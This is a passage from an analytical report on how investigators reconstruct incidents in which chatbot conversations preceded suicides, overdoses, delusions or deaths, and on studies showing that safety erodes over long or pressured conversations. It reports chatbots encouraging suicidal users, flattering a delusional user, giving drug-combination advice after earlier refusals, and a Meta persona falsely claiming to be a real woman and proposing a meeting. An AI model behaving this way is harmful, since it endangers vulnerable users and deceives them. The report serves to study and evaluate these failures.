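The investigator then compares the log's timestamps with evidence of what else was happening at the time. Clinics and pharmacies have records of diagnoses and prescriptions, relatives remember quarrels and sleepless nights, and the police have call records and their own reports.

The order of events can change the interpretation of a case. Nolan, citing Rolling Stone, recounts the death of Alex Taylor, a 35-year-old American with serious mental illness. On 25 April 2025 he told ChatGPT that he planned violence and expected to die. Its first replies appeared to encourage him, and later ones urged him to seek help. The same day his father called the police, hoping to get him a psychiatric evaluation, and officers shot Taylor when they arrived. The chat log alone shows only that ChatGPT urged him to seek help late in the conversation. Matching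 it to the police call record would show how long the encouraging replies went on while someone could still have intervened.

A timeline can also reveal causes that barely appear in the log. Brooks's 300 hours fell within three weeks to a month, or 10 to 14 hours a day. Someone on that schedule is probably sleeping badly, and lack of sleep can itself worsen mania and paranoia.

Suicide researchers use a method called the psychological autopsy for this stage. Psychologists and psychiatrists in Los Angeles developed it in the late 1950s to help the county coroner with possible suicides. Often months after the death, an interviewer asks relatives, friends and clinicians about the person's moods, illnesses, drug use, losses and last days. The researchers then compare these accounts with medical and police records to judge the person's state of mind and likely diagnosis.

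The method has well-known biases, including hindsight. Everyone involved knows the outcome, so a remark that nobody noticed at the time later looks like a warning sign. The interviewer usually knows the outcome too and may press harder on details that fit it.

The informants are also grieving. Some feel guilty and play down quarrels at home, while others are angry and look for someone to blame. A family that is suing a company also has a financial interest in the answer, even if every relative is honest. Parents often know little about what a teenager thinks in private.

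Finally, many of these studies have no control group. Suppose that 80 of 100 teenagers who died by suicide had used a chatbot for company. The figure would be alarming if only 20 of 100 similar living teenagers had done so, but it would mean little if 80 had. In better studies, researchers conduct the same interviews about a comparison group, such as living people or people who died in accidents. A study of chatbots would need the comparison group's chat logs too.

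A chat log corrects some of these faults because it was written before the death, partly by the person who died. But a reader who knows the outcome will still find meaning in a message like "I'm so tired". People also exaggerate, joke and write fiction when they talk to chatbots. One remedy is to mix in logs from users who lived and ask readers to judge them all without knowing which are which.

### Labelling the messages

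Long chat logs are too big to assess by impression. Reading a million words at 250 words a minute would take about 67 hours. Wong's *The Chatbot-Delusion Crisis* mentions a lawsuit over a manic user whose 1,460 messages ChatGPT allegedly answered within 48 hours, about one every two minutes. Without systematic counts, investigators can end up judging ten thousand replies by the worst ten.

Investigators code the chat log to count how often particular things happen in it. They write a codebook of labels, such as "user mentions suicide", "chatbot gives a crisis referral" or "chatbot discourages telling a relative", and apply it to every message or to a random sample. At least two people should code part of the log separately to check whether they apply the labels the same way. Anyone with the full log can do this work, by hand or with software.

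Landymore reports that Adler ran Brooks's conversation through classifiers that OpenAI had developed in research with MIT and released publicly. They labelled more than 85% of ChatGPT's messages as showing "unwavering agreement" with Brooks, and more than 90% as affirming his uniqueness. Adler concluded that anyone at OpenAI who had been using these tools would have seen the signs.

The percentages need to be interpreted with care. *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (2025) describes the first set of these classifiers, 25 programs that use a language model to look for emotional cues, such as loneliness in a user's messages or pet names in the chatbot's. It presents the results as descriptive statistics about patterns of use and does not claim high precision for individual interactions. Adler applied the tools to one man's chats, and it isn't clear whether he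 used the same version. Landymore gives no comparable figure for ordinary conversations, in which chatbots also agree with people a great deal, often correctly. The 85% would be less striking if a typical conversation about homework scored 70%.

The finding still makes it hard to argue that the flattery was undetectable. Adler told Nolan that OpenAI had the classifiers but that their signal was "disconnected from the rest of the safety loop". But OpenAI had not said whether it was running them on live conversations, so Adler's scores cannot show what the company saw at the time. The same limit probably applies to the 377 flagged messages in the Raine complaint. In response to Adler's findings, OpenAI told Nolan that Brooks had used an earlier version of ChatGPT and that the company had since improved how the chatbot responds to people in distress.

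### Replaying the conversation

A chatbot picks its words partly at random, so the same message can get a safe reply one time and a dangerous one another time. To learn whether a dangerous reply was rare or common, an investigator gives the same model the whole conversation up to that point, generates many replies and counts how often the dangerous one recurs.

A dangerous reply can be rare on any one turn and still be likely over a long conversation. If a model has a 3% chance of giving a dangerous reply on each turn, and the turns are independent, the user has a 95% chance of seeing at least one in 100 turns. An investigator who replays a single turn 100 times and sees nothing dangerous can therefore rule out a rate of 3% with about 95% confidence. The investigator can't rule out a rate of 1%, because more than a third of such tests would produce no dangerous reply at that rate.

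Replays can also isolate a cause. The investigator can remove the stored memory, cut the first 200 messages or swap in an older version of the model, then count the dangerous replies again. If the dangerous reply appears in 40% of runs with the full history and 2% with only the last message, the history accounts for most of the dangerous replies. But a replay can test only one reply at a time. It can't show how the rest of the conversation would have gone, because the user would have written something else if the chatbot had answered differently.

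The company is best placed to reconstruct an incident, because it has the old models, the hidden instructions and the chatbot's memory from the time. Outsiders usually work through the API, a connection for software developers that may lack the consumer product's instructions and filters. *LLM Spirals of Delusion* (2026), an audit of how chatbots handle delusional and conspiratorial thinking in 20-turn conversations, compared API output with the chat interfaces that people use, and notes that researchers almost never test those interfaces. A safe reply through the API therefore doesn't prove that the user's app would have given one. Once a company withdraws a model, outsiders may be unable to run it at all.

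### How a press report becomes a case

Few incidents get anything like this treatment. Most enter the research literature through public databases, whose entries come mainly from the news. *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* (Mengesha, Owen and colleagues, 2026) describes how two of the largest databases work.

The AI Incident Database accepts submissions from volunteers, and human editors group them into incidents. Its definition covers any "alleged harm or near harm event" in which an AI system is implicated, so an entry does not mean anyone has established what happened. When Mengesha and colleagues counted, it held 1,460 incidents, and 123 named contributors had sent in 84% of the submissions. The OECD's AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor takes clusters of news articles from a commercial service and uses language models to sort them into incidents, potential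 dangers and unrelated stories. It handles articles in a rolling four-day window, so a death in April, a lawsuit in August and a court filing in November can be recorded as three incidents.

The AI Incident Database's entry for Adam Raine shows how separate reports can repeat a single source. The entry's title includes the word "allegedly", and its reports include Misaligned Mag's *Into the Chatbot Abyss* (2025), a commentary on the family's complaint. *Into the Chatbot Abyss* takes its quotations from the complaint and adds opinions about OpenAI's priorities, but no new evidence about the conversations. A researcher who treated it as independent confirmation would count the same allegation twice.

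### What 1,331 coded incidents can show

*Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* (Jiao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) is the largest study so far of incidents involving children that uses databases of this kind. It covers 1,331 cases in which AI played a material part and someone under 18 was harmed or plausibly at risk. The cases go well beyond chatbots and include fake nude images of classmates, recommendation algorithms and a school's weapons detector that mistook a bag of chips for a gun.

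Coders labelled each case with one harm to an individual, one harm to society and one primary "failure mode", the mechanism most directly implicated in the harm.

| Group of failure modes | Incidents | Largest types within it |
|---|---|---|
| Human, organisational and deployment failures | 779 | Violation of contextual norms (398), breach of governance rules (227), overreliance or misleadingly human-like design (146) |
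| Misuse | 297 | Malicious use (228) |
| Technical failures of the model | 196 | Poor reliability (128), fabrication (47) |
| Privacy and data handling | 59 | Leaks of private information |

Jiao and colleagues conclude that testing models alone cannot anticipate most of the documented harm to children, because technical failures are the primary mode in only 15% of cases. This supports the idea that a product can hurt people without malfunctioning, but the support is weaker than it appears from that figure.

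The study counts each case under only one failure mode, the one its coders judge to be primary. Its example is the suicide of a 14-year-old boy after months of conversation with a character on Character.AI, a service that offers chatbots with personalities. The coders chose overreliance or misleadingly human-like design as the primary failure. They also noted that the product did not direct users who showed signs of self-harm to crisis support, but the study does not count contributing failures. A coder who considered the missing safeguard primary would have counted the death in a different category based on the same facts.

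The coders often disagreed. On a random sample of 150 cases, their agreement on failure modes was 0.67 on Krippendorff's alpha, a scale on which 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no better than chance. The usual threshold for firm conclusions is 0.80, and the study calls these findings provisional. The study also classifies the Character.AI case inconsistently. The worked example classes the harm as physical because the boy died, but another passage lists the case among representative psychological harms. Anyone who used the study's 69 self-harm cases to count suicides would therefore miss at least one.

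The totals also depend on how the databases list events. The OECD monitor supplied 86% of the cases. Jiao and colleagues excluded duplicates, but they warn that the databases may still list related events separately. More importantly, news stories almost never include filter scores or review records. Coders who work from the news can record that a chatbot encouraged a child to self-harm, but they can't tell whether a filter missed the conversation or flagged it and nobody read the flag.

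### Estimating a trend from thin records

A growing number of incidents may mean that chatbots have become more dangerous, that more people use them, or that reporters have become more interested. Mengesha and colleagues try to separate these explanations by estimating harm and exposure independently. Their main example is how often chatbots encouraged suicidal thoughts or self-harm, or failed to discourage them, when American users sought support.

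The databases were little help. The OECD monitor returned 8 matching entries for 2024 and 77 for 2025. After the researchers removed duplicates and general stories about the problem, one case remained for 2024 and three for 2025. In the AI Incident Database, a few broad entries, including one based on OpenAI's own statistics, raised the count of harms for 2025 to between 10,014 and 110,025.

The researchers estimated the harm indirectly. They applied OpenAI's figure that 0.15% of weekly users show signs of suicidal planning to estimates of American chatbot use, and got about 4 million relevant conversations in 2024 and 12 million in 2025. They then used OpenAI's test scores to estimate that about 60% of replies were undesirable until July 2025, 20% in August and September, and 8% for the rest of the year. This gives 2.4 million harmful conversations in 2024 and 4 million in 2025. The number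 of harmful conversations grew by a factor of about 1.7 while the number of relevant conversations tripled, so the harmful share fell from 60% to about 33%. Under the framework, this pattern counts as "mitigating". When the researchers simulated the uncertainty in their estimates, the result was "mitigating" 58.6% of the time and "escalating", the most worrying label, 9.8% of the time.

The share falls almost entirely because of OpenAI's scores. The calculation uses the same 0.15% for both years and for every chatbot, so nothing else in it could lower the share. The 60% and 8% figures are probably too high for ordinary use, because they come from deliberately difficult conversations. The example shows convincingly that the number of bad replies can rise while the risk per conversation falls. The totals in the millions are much less reliable, and they count bad replies rather than injured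 people.

### The cases nobody sees

Mengesha and colleagues list six conditions for an incident to enter a database. Someone must notice the harm, connect it to AI, keep a record and tell someone else, and then the people who run the database must find the report and judge it relevant. If each condition excluded half of the remaining incidents, fewer than 2% would enter the database. Dramatic harm to an articulate English speaker is the most likely to be recorded. There is almost no chance of a report about a man who slowly stops seeing his friends because a chatbot is easier company.

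Lawsuits narrow the sample of incidents further, because a family needs a log, a lawyer and a reason to think the chatbot was at fault. A log in which the chatbot urged someone to call a doctor will seldom lead to a complaint. Both sides then publish the excerpts that help them. Litigated cases can show that a kind of failure happens but not how often, and they almost certainly make the average conversation look worse than it is.

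Only the companies can search millions of logs for people who had similar conversations and lived, or who died without anyone connecting their deaths to the conversations. In *About Chatbot Psychosis*, Raicu notes Adler's warning that companies tend to publish data that reflects well on them. Researchers outside the companies have less to work with. The MIT team whose work Wong describes tried to map how such breakdowns might unfold, and the researchers in Stanford HAI's *AI's Delusional Spirals and What to Do About Them* had the logs of 19 users.

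Nolan cites an estimate of at least 17 reported delusional spirals after long chatbot conversations, while OpenAI's percentages imply that about 560,000 ChatGPT users show possible signs of psychosis or mania every week. The first figure is based on stories that reached the press and the second on signs in text, whatever caused them, so the number of people chatbots have made delusional could be almost anywhere between the two.

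### A checklist for assigning an incident

An investigator should apply these questions to one exchange at a time, because months of conversation can contain several kinds of failure.

1. Did a rule or filter in force on that date cover the exchange? If not, no safeguard existed for it. An unpublished guideline would change this answer, and so would a corrected date or model version.
2. If a safeguard covered it, did the system register the danger? If not, this is a missed detection. A score above the threshold or a flag from that day would change the assignment to question 3. A score that someone computed later would not.
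3. If the system registered the danger, did the response that the rules required follow? If not, the company detected the danger and failed to act on it. A record that a banner appeared, an alert went out or a reviewer followed the procedure would move the exchange to question 4.
4. Did the user come to harm even though the required response arrived? Then the safeguard worked as designed and did not help. Display records showing that the banner never loaded would send the exchange back to question 3. If the chatbot gave a referral and then broke a rule in its next message, that message needs its own assessment from question 1.
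5. Are the company's records missing? Then nobody can separate a missed detection from an ignored flag, and the honest entry is "one or the other". ChatGPT's flattery of Brooks belongs here. His messages to OpenAI's support staff belong under question 3 if Adler's account is right, because Brooks described the harm to them and they did not pass it on.

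## Whether safeguards miss danger, and whether long conversations make it worse

On 26 August 2025, OpenAI admitted that its filters sometimes underrate severe content and that in long exchanges "parts of the model's safety training may degrade". In its example, ChatGPT correctly points to a hotline when someone first mentions suicidal intent, but many messages later gives an answer that goes against its safeguards. The company said it was adjusting the filters' thresholds.

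These weaknesses require different evidence because a filter can underrate the danger of the first message in a conversation, while a decline over a long conversation appears only when someone compares late replies with early ones. OpenAI confirmed in its statement that both had happened, but it published no rates for either.

### Shamblin, Nelson and Prestatyn

Zane Shamblin, a 23-year-old from Texas, died by suicide on 25 July 2025. CNN reviewed nearly 70 pages of his chats with ChatGPT from the hours before his death, along with excerpts from thousands of earlier pages. Its report, republished by KTVZ, found that the chatbot repeatedly encouraged him as he discussed ending his life. He wrote openly about his preparations, and ChatGPT mostly replied with affirmations. It first sent him a hotline number after about four and a half hours, according to the report. His parents are suing OpenAI.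 The family says his casual conversations about recipes and coursework became intense emotional exchanges after OpenAI released GPT-4o, according to PolitiFact.

On that last night the referral came late, whereas in OpenAI's example it came early. The safeguards could still have weakened over the preceding months, if ChatGPT's memory carried the tone of thousands of earlier pages into the final conversation. But many messages were explicit about the danger, so either the filters scored them too low or the system did not act on the scores.

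Sam Nelson, a 19-year-old college student in California, died of an accidental overdose in May 2025. His parents sued OpenAI a year later, alleging that he had relied on ChatGPT for advice on combining drugs. They claim it encouraged him to take a prescription drug for nausea caused by a herbal product, and that the two, together with alcohol, killed him (Insurance Journal, *California Suit Claims OpenAI Chatbot Gave Advice That Led to Fatal Overdose*, 2026). They say ChatGPT "actively recommended" the mixture on the day of the overdose (Bloomberg Law, *OpenAI Hit With Overdose Suit Targeting ChatGPT Drug Advice*, 2026).

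According to The Verge Today's account of the lawsuit, the parents also allege that ChatGPT initially "shut down" conversations about drugs and alcohol, and began giving Nelson dosage information after GPT-4o launched in spring 2024. PPC Land (2026) reports that they accuse OpenAI of deliberately removing safety measures to increase engagement. If they are right, the refusals stopped because OpenAI replaced the model, not because a conversation had grown too long. These causes are easy to confuse in a log that spans several models, because later replies both follow a longer history and come from a newer model.

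Tristan Roberts, 18, murdered his mother, Angela Shellis, in Prestatyn, Wales, in October 2025 and received a life sentence with a minimum term of 22 years and six months. The Crown Prosecution Service's *Man sentenced for murdering his mother* describes weeks of planning and research, citing evidence from his laptop. LBC (2026) reports that he used DeepSeek, a chatbot from a Chinese company, and also spent hours on the chat platform Discord, where he wrote openly about killing his mother. According to the OECD's *Teenager Uses AI Chatbot to Plan and Execute Mother's Murder in Wales* (2026), the chatbot advised him "after initial refusals". An AI system generated that summary from news coverage, so it is weak evidence for the exact order of the messages.

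A model can refuse a request and later answer it even if its safeguard has not weakened. If it refuses nine times out of ten throughout, it has a 65% chance of answering at least once when someone asks ten times.

### How a constant error rate adds up

Let p be the probability that a chatbot replies safely to a risky message. If p is constant and errors are independent, the chance of at least one unsafe reply in n risky turns is 1 − pⁿ. With p = 0.99, that chance is about 10% over 10 turns and 63% over 100. According to the Raine complaint, a filter flagged 377 messages for self-harm. Over that many turns, the chance is 98%, and raising p to 0.999 would still leave it at 31%. To keep the risk below 5% over 100 turns, the chatbot would have to average no more than one unsafe reply in about 1,950.

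A company that reports 99% safe replies may therefore be telling the truth, and so may a family whose log contains several unsafe ones.

Errors are unlikely to be fully independent, however. Suppose that 90% of users never get an unsafe reply, and that the other 10%, because of how they write or what they write about, get one on 10% of risky turns. The average error rate is still 1%. But after 100 risky turns, only about 10% of users have seen an unsafe reply, rather than the 63% predicted by the simple formula, and those users have typically seen about ten. In this case, the formula overstates how many users are exposed and understates how many unsafe replies each of them sees.

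In a true decline, p itself falls. If a chatbot's error rate starts at 1% and rises by a tenth of a percentage point with each turn, it reaches about 11% by turn 100. That chatbot would give about six unsafe replies in 100 turns on average, compared with one for a chatbot that stayed at 1%. Most users of either chatbot would see at least one, so counting the conversations that contain a failure doesn't distinguish the two well. It is more informative to compare when the failures occur, because turns 81 to 100 would contain about five times as many unsafe replies as turns 1 to 20 for the declining chatbot, and about the same number for the constant one.

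A higher error rate later in a conversation does not prove that length causes the errors. Someone whose condition is getting worse will send messages on turn 80 that are harder to handle than those on turn 5, and the error rate may rise only for that reason. A tester can separate the two causes by sending the same message after a short history, a long harmless one and a long troubled one. If the reply gets worse after both long histories, length matters, but if it gets worse only after the troubled one, the content of the conversation matters more.

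A company has to make every reply more reliable if its model's error rate stays constant throughout a conversation. If the model becomes less reliable as a conversation gets longer, the company could also reduce errors by shortening the history the model reads or having a second system check the whole conversation.

### Why a model might weaken

A language model chooses each word based on the text so far, including its own earlier replies. Salmani and Lewis (2026), in *Evaluating Language Model Safety Across Long Adversarial Conversations*, suggest several ways this could weaken a refusal. If the model has made a partial concession, that concession stays in the conversation, and the model may be more likely to continue it than to refuse. Repeating a request also makes it more prominent in the history. Models attend unevenly to long texts, so an early warning sign can lose its influence. And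 because developers mostly train refusals on short examples, a conversation of a hundred messages is unlike most of what the model has learned from.

Sycophancy, the tendency to adopt the user's position, may contribute, since users express more of their position as a conversation goes on. Salmani and Lewis did not test these hypotheses separately.

Long conversations may weaken a model's ability to detect danger as well as its refusals. Mock, Chen and colleagues cite a preregistered study by Kalinich and colleagues (2026) which suggests that models identify suicidal thinking less accurately as a conversation gets deeper. A model with this weakness could refuse as reliably as before when it detects danger, but fail to detect it more often.

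### From single questions to long conversations

An early study, *Evaluation of Alignment Between Large Language Models and Expert Clinicians in Suicide Risk Assessment* (2025), by McBain and colleagues at the American research institute RAND, put 30 questions about suicide to ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, 100 times each. It compared the results with clinicians' ratings of how risky each question was. None of the chatbots directly answered the questions that clinicians had rated most dangerous, but they did not reliably distinguish between intermediate levels of risk. Because the study tested each question in isolation, it could not show whether the safeguards would still work late in a long conversation.

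Salmani and Lewis tested much longer exchanges. They gave three models with publicly available weights two requests, one for specialised medical advice and one for dangerous information about weapons. A second copy of the same model played a user who kept pursuing the request. They first allowed each side two possible messages at every step and followed every resulting conversation up to the model's sixth reply. They then sampled 2,500 conversations for each combination of model and request, up to the fifty-first reply. Llama Guard 4, a safety classifier from Meta, labelled each reply safe or unsafe.

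| Model | Request | Safe at first reply | Safe at sixth reply | Safe at fifty-first reply |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B | Medical | 90% | 46% | 28% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | Weapons | 100% | 55% | 38% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | Medical | 100% | 43% | 22% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | Weapons | 100% | 61% | 44% |
| Gemma-4-26B | Medical | 85% | 38% | 15% |
| Gemma-4-26B | Weapons | 100% | 52% | 36% |

The share of safe replies fell as conversations went on, and errors accumulating at a constant rate cannot explain that. Each percentage is the share of replies at one position that were safe, so a model with a steady 10% error rate would still score 90% at the fifty-first reply.

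It also fell quickly. Between two thirds and three quarters of each drop had happened by the sixth reply, so a company that looks for this problem only in very long conversations may miss most of it.

The model's replies continued to get worse after the first 30 or 40 messages, even though Llama Guard labelled about half or more of the simulated user's messages safe for much of the remaining conversation. This supports the idea that the accumulated history was affecting the replies, and not just increasingly extreme user messages. But a harmless-looking follow-up question can still pursue a harmful goal, and Llama Guard may have judged late replies more harshly because of the conversation around them. Salmani and Lewis accept that their design cannot separate the effect of length from that of repetition.

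The experiment resembles the reported sequence in the Prestatyn case more than Shamblin's last night, because its user keeps seeking forbidden information rather than behaving like a person in crisis. The models were also fairly small and ran without the filters that commercial products add.

### When the crisis becomes explicit

In *Simulating Psychological Risks in Human-AI Interactions*, Archiwaranguprok, Albrecht and colleagues (2025) found a different pattern when they simulated people in distress. They started from 18 reported cases, three each for addiction, anorexia, depression, homicide, psychosis and suicide. They used GPT-5 to turn these into 2,160 scenarios with users of different ages, sexes and incomes, and to write each user's messages in advance. The messages moved through clinical stages, from early signs to acute crisis. Four models answered them, producing 157,054 turns,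 about 18 per conversation. GPT-5-mini then judged whether each reply made further harm more likely, less likely or neither.

Across all four models, it judged that 37% of replies made matters worse, but the models differed widely. GPT-5 improved matters in 76% of its replies at the first stage and 93% at the fourth, while the share that made matters worse fell from 21% to 7%. Euryale, a model that hobbyists adapted for role-play and companionship, improved matters in only about 26% of its replies at both stages.

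GPT-5 did worst at the beginning of conversations, when the signs of danger were faint, so performance does not always worsen as a conversation gets longer. The later messages were easier to recognise as a crisis, and any effect of length was too small to cancel that advantage. Because the danger and the length increased together, the experiment cannot show whether GPT-5 would have done even better if the same explicit message had come first.

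The grading may also exaggerate the early failures. GPT-5-mini received a description of the whole scenario, including the harm it was supposed to lead to, but not the earlier conversation. The description made clear that a child's cheerful remark about a "secret best friend" belonged to a story about addiction, but the chatbot had to reply without that information.

Only the homicide scenarios had a fifth stage. GPT-5 improved matters in 92% of replies there, the same as at the fourth stage, but the other three models did worse than before. Gemma 3 fell from 68% to 51%, and Euryale improved matters in only 7% of replies. Part of the fall comes from the change of subject, because the fourth stage combines five conditions and the fifth covers only homicide, one of the hardest.

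### Faint signs and persistent teenagers

Subtle warning signs remained difficult for much newer models. For *SAFE-Teen*, Mock, Chen and colleagues (2026) had clinicians write 106 scenarios about users aged 13 to 17, with 983 variants. A language model played the teenager in 32,555 conversations of up to 20 exchanges with 18 chatbots. The scoring covered 22 safety criteria, such as whether the chatbot checks for immediate danger and avoids giving a diagnosis.

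The researchers ran each scenario with no added instructions and again with a prompt that gave the user's age range and told the chatbot to put the teenager's safety first. The overall failure rate was 43.3% without the prompt and 24.9% with it. Without the prompt, individual models' failure rates ranged from 14.0% for GPT-6.1 Sol to 62.4% for Gemini 3.8 Flash.

Those averages can be much higher than the error rate in each conversation, because a chatbot failed a criterion in a scenario if it failed in any of about nine variants. This is another case of the accumulation problem. When Mock and colleagues compared matched conversations, the failure rate without the prompt was 19.9% when the teenager accepted outside help and 23.7% when the teenager declined it.

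In scenarios where a teenager showed risk factors for suicide without mentioning it, chatbots failed to respond properly 52% of the time, with or without the prompt. The prompt did cut failures on emotional dependence from 54% to 15%. Apparently, an instruction can stop a chatbot from doing something it specifically names, but does not teach the chatbot to recognise indirect signs of risk.

Some of the chatbots record their reasoning before they reply. When a teenager's opening message contained a detail that clinicians had marked as important, the reasoning omitted it only 1% of the time. In 30% of cases, it mentioned the detail without connecting it to a risk. When these models missed a danger, it was therefore usually because they treated the detail as background. The percentages are approximate because the recorded reasoning may be incomplete and another language model labelled it.

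Mock and colleagues also came closest to isolating the effect of the user's behavior. When a chatbot refused a request or set a limit, they copied the conversation and continued it in separate versions. In one the teenager accepted the limit, and in another the teenager pushed back. Without the added prompt, pushing back raised the failure rate by 11.9 percentage points for help with substance misuse, 11.8 for mental-health diagnosis and 9.7 for medication advice. With the prompt, the increases were 4.0, 9.9 and 7.7 points.

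The versions branched from the same history, so the difference came from the teenager's resistance and what followed from it. This suggests that some of the apparent decline with length is a response to pressure, which has more opportunities to build up in a long conversation. The finding is relevant to Nelson's case because his parents allege that refusals gave way to personalised drug advice. But an increase of 12 points over a few messages cannot by itself explain a change that they say lasted a year and that they attribute to a new model.

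### Live products

Most of these tests used the API rather than the finished products, but *Assessing AI Companion Chatbot Safety for Vulnerable Users* (Liao, Lim and colleagues, 2026) used the public interfaces. A language model played six people with different backgrounds, from a teenage boy to an elderly widow, in 960 conversations of 20 turns. The person was thinking about suicide in half the conversations and had a plan in the other half. GPT-5.4 checked the conversations for nine kinds of harmful behaviour, including validating harmful beliefs and discouraging professional care.

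| Product | Conversations with at least five harmful instances |
|---|---|
| Character.AI, "Therapist" character | 92.5% |
| Character.AI, "Bully Cheerleader" character | 86.7% |
| Character.AI, "Best Friend" character | 85.0% |
| Grok 4.3 | 82.5% |
| Replika | 76.7% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 35.8% |
| GPT-5.5 | 16.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 10.0% |

GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5 did far better than the companion apps, but 48.3% and 46.7% of their conversations, respectively, still contained at least one harmful instance. If GPT-5.5's errors had been independent and evenly spread, its 48.3% rate would imply an error rate of about 3% per reply and fewer than one flawed reply per conversation. Its conversations actually averaged 2.1 harmful instances. One reply can contain several, which explains some of the excess, but the harm was evidently concentrated in certain conversations, and this clustering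 makes the simple formula unreliable.

Products again differed in how their responses changed when the person was planning suicide rather than only thinking about it. The share of GPT-5.5 conversations with at least five harmful instances fell from 23.3% to 10.0%, much as GPT-5 had improved in the earlier simulations, while Grok's share rose from 65% to 100%. GPT-5.4 rated Character.AI's characters as fully recognising the danger in 62% to 88% of conversations when the person was thinking about suicide, but in only 17% to 28% when the person had a plan.

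Those Character.AI results support the first explanation in its simplest form, because the product often failed to take an explicit plan seriously enough. Grok's results fit that explanation less well. It recognised the danger in 85% of conversations overall and still did extensive harm in most of them, so better detection alone would not have fixed the problem.

Liao and colleagues compare stages and products, not early and late turns, so their data provide little evidence on whether safety declines as conversations get longer. On some products, though, 20 turns were nearly always enough to produce a serious failure.

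### The developers' own scores

OpenAI reports much better results after an update to GPT-5, which *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) dates to 3 October 2025. OpenAI says the update reduced replies that fell short of its standards by 65% to 80%. In difficult test conversations, compliance rose from 77% to 91% on suicide and self-harm, and from 50% to 97% on emotional reliance. The Decoder reports that outside experts reviewed more than 1,800 replies and judged that GPT-5 gave 39% to 52% fewer problematic ones than GPT-4o. OpenAI also says the new model was over 95% reliable in longer, more challenging conversations.

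A 95% safety rate can refer to whole conversations or to individual replies. If 95% of long conversations stay safe, one in 20 goes wrong. If 95% of replies are safe and errors are independent, a user with 100 risky turns is almost certain to see at least one unsafe reply.

Comparing safety at different conversation lengths would be more informative than either number. AIGazine, relaying a report from TestingCatalog News, describes an evaluation chart in which the August version of GPT-5 became less safe as conversations grew longer, while the October version stayed near 100%. If that second-hand description is accurate, the chart is direct evidence of a decline in a leading commercial model, and evidence that developers can remove most of it within weeks.

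Yet OpenAI later found much left to improve. Its *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (May 2026) reports that new training improved safe responses in long single conversations by 50% for suicide and self-harm and by 16% for harm to others. When the warning signs were spread across separate conversations, safe responses improved by 39% and 52%, respectively, on GPT-5.5 Instant, then ChatGPT's default model.

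OpenAI did not publish the rates before or after. But a rate cannot exceed 100%, so if safe responses to suicide and self-harm rose by half, they started at no more than 67%. If OpenAI meant 50 percentage points, they started at no more than 50%. Either way, at least a third of the responses in that test had been unsafe, more than six months after OpenAI announced reliability above 95%. Both announcements can be true, because OpenAI designed the May test around especially hard cases in which earlier messages change the meaning of a later request. But a reader who knew only the October figure would not have known how poorly the model handled those cases.

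The May update also introduced safety summaries, short notes that a separate model writes about signs of danger. ChatGPT can use them in later conversations to take earlier ones into account, which a filter for single messages cannot do. OpenAI keeps the summaries for a limited time and uses them only for serious concerns. In more than 4,000 evaluations, they scored 4.93 out of 5 for relevance and 4.34 for factual accuracy, so they usually concern the right subject but sometimes get details wrong. An error could lead ChatGPT to treat a harmless user as a risk or to overlook someone in danger.

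### Who played the user and who graded the replies

In all four of the independent simulations, language models stood in for people on both sides of the test.

| Test | Who wrote the user's messages | Who graded the replies | Human checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Archiwaranguprok and colleagues | GPT-5, in advance | GPT-5-mini | One researcher with a background in psychology checked a sample of scenarios |
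| Salmani and Lewis | A copy of the model under test | Llama Guard 4 | None of the grades |
| Liao and colleagues | Gemma 3 27B | GPT-5.4 | Six experts rated the definitions in the scoring guide |
| Mock and colleagues | GPT-5.6 Terra | Claude Sonnet 5.5 | Ten clinicians graded 30 conversations |

The rankings show little sign that graders favour models from their own developer. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5 did best under a grader from OpenAI, and OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol did best under a grader from Anthropic when the added prompt was left out. The simulations from 2025 are more exposed to this bias, because OpenAI's models wrote the scenarios and the user's messages and graded the replies, and the model that came first was also OpenAI's.

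The more serious problem is how well any grader matches clinical judgement. In the comparison by Mock and colleagues, Claude Sonnet 5.5 agreed with the majority of clinicians 91% of the time, but most of those decisions were about whether a criterion applied at all. On the quality of the replies, agreement was 0.66 on a scale where 1 is perfect, based on only 58 judgements. Errors of this size should not change the finding of a large difference, such as the one between Replika and Claude, but they may account for a gap of a few points between two chatbots.

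Simulated users have limits that better grading would not remove. Clinicians found the simulated teenagers realistic, but no teenagers checked them. In the 2025 simulations, the user's messages were written in advance, so the crisis came even if the chatbot replied kindly and effectively. The persistent user in Salmani and Lewis's experiment never lost interest, whereas real people close the app, change the subject, hide things or return weeks later. ChatGPT may also remember some of what they said before. The longest of these tests ran to about a hundred messages in one session, while Shamblin's log ran to thousands of pages over months.

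Developers can study real conversations of that length. OpenAI, for example, could take the conversations in which a user showed signs of danger and calculate the share of unsafe replies at each turn, separately for each model version. People would need to grade a random sample of the replies, because a filter that underrates the danger in late messages would also hide the decline in safety.

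## Whether replies that break no rule can do harm

Tests such as SAFE-Teen count the replies that a grader judges unsafe. A chatbot could pass every check and still leave someone worse off, either because its maker's rules permit something dangerous or because hundreds of acceptable replies together cause harm that no single one would. This is the second explanation, that the safeguards worked as designed and harm still followed. Testing it on a real case requires checking whether any single reply broke the rules in force at the time, which is clearer for some deaths than for others.

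### A meeting that the rules allowed

Thongbue Wongbandue was 76 and had cognitive problems after a stroke. In March 2025 he left his home in New Jersey to meet "Big sis Billie", a chatbot persona that Meta offered on Facebook Messenger. Reuters reported in August that the chatbot had flirted with him, assured him it was a real woman and given him an address in New York. He fell on the way and died three days later.

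Reuters had also obtained Meta's internal standards for chatbot behaviour, a document of more than 200 pages that Meta confirmed was authentic. The standards allowed romantic or "sensual" conversation with children, but Meta removed that passage after Reuters asked about it. They did not require chatbots to give accurate information. According to Reuters, they also did not stop a chatbot from telling users it was real or proposing to meet them in person.

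On that account, none of the replies that drew Wongbandue out of the house broke Meta's rules, so a filter that enforced those rules perfectly would have passed them all. The case is therefore hard to describe as a failure of a safeguard. The fall was an accident, and how much of it to attribute to the chatbot is a separate question.

### Affection as a reason to stay

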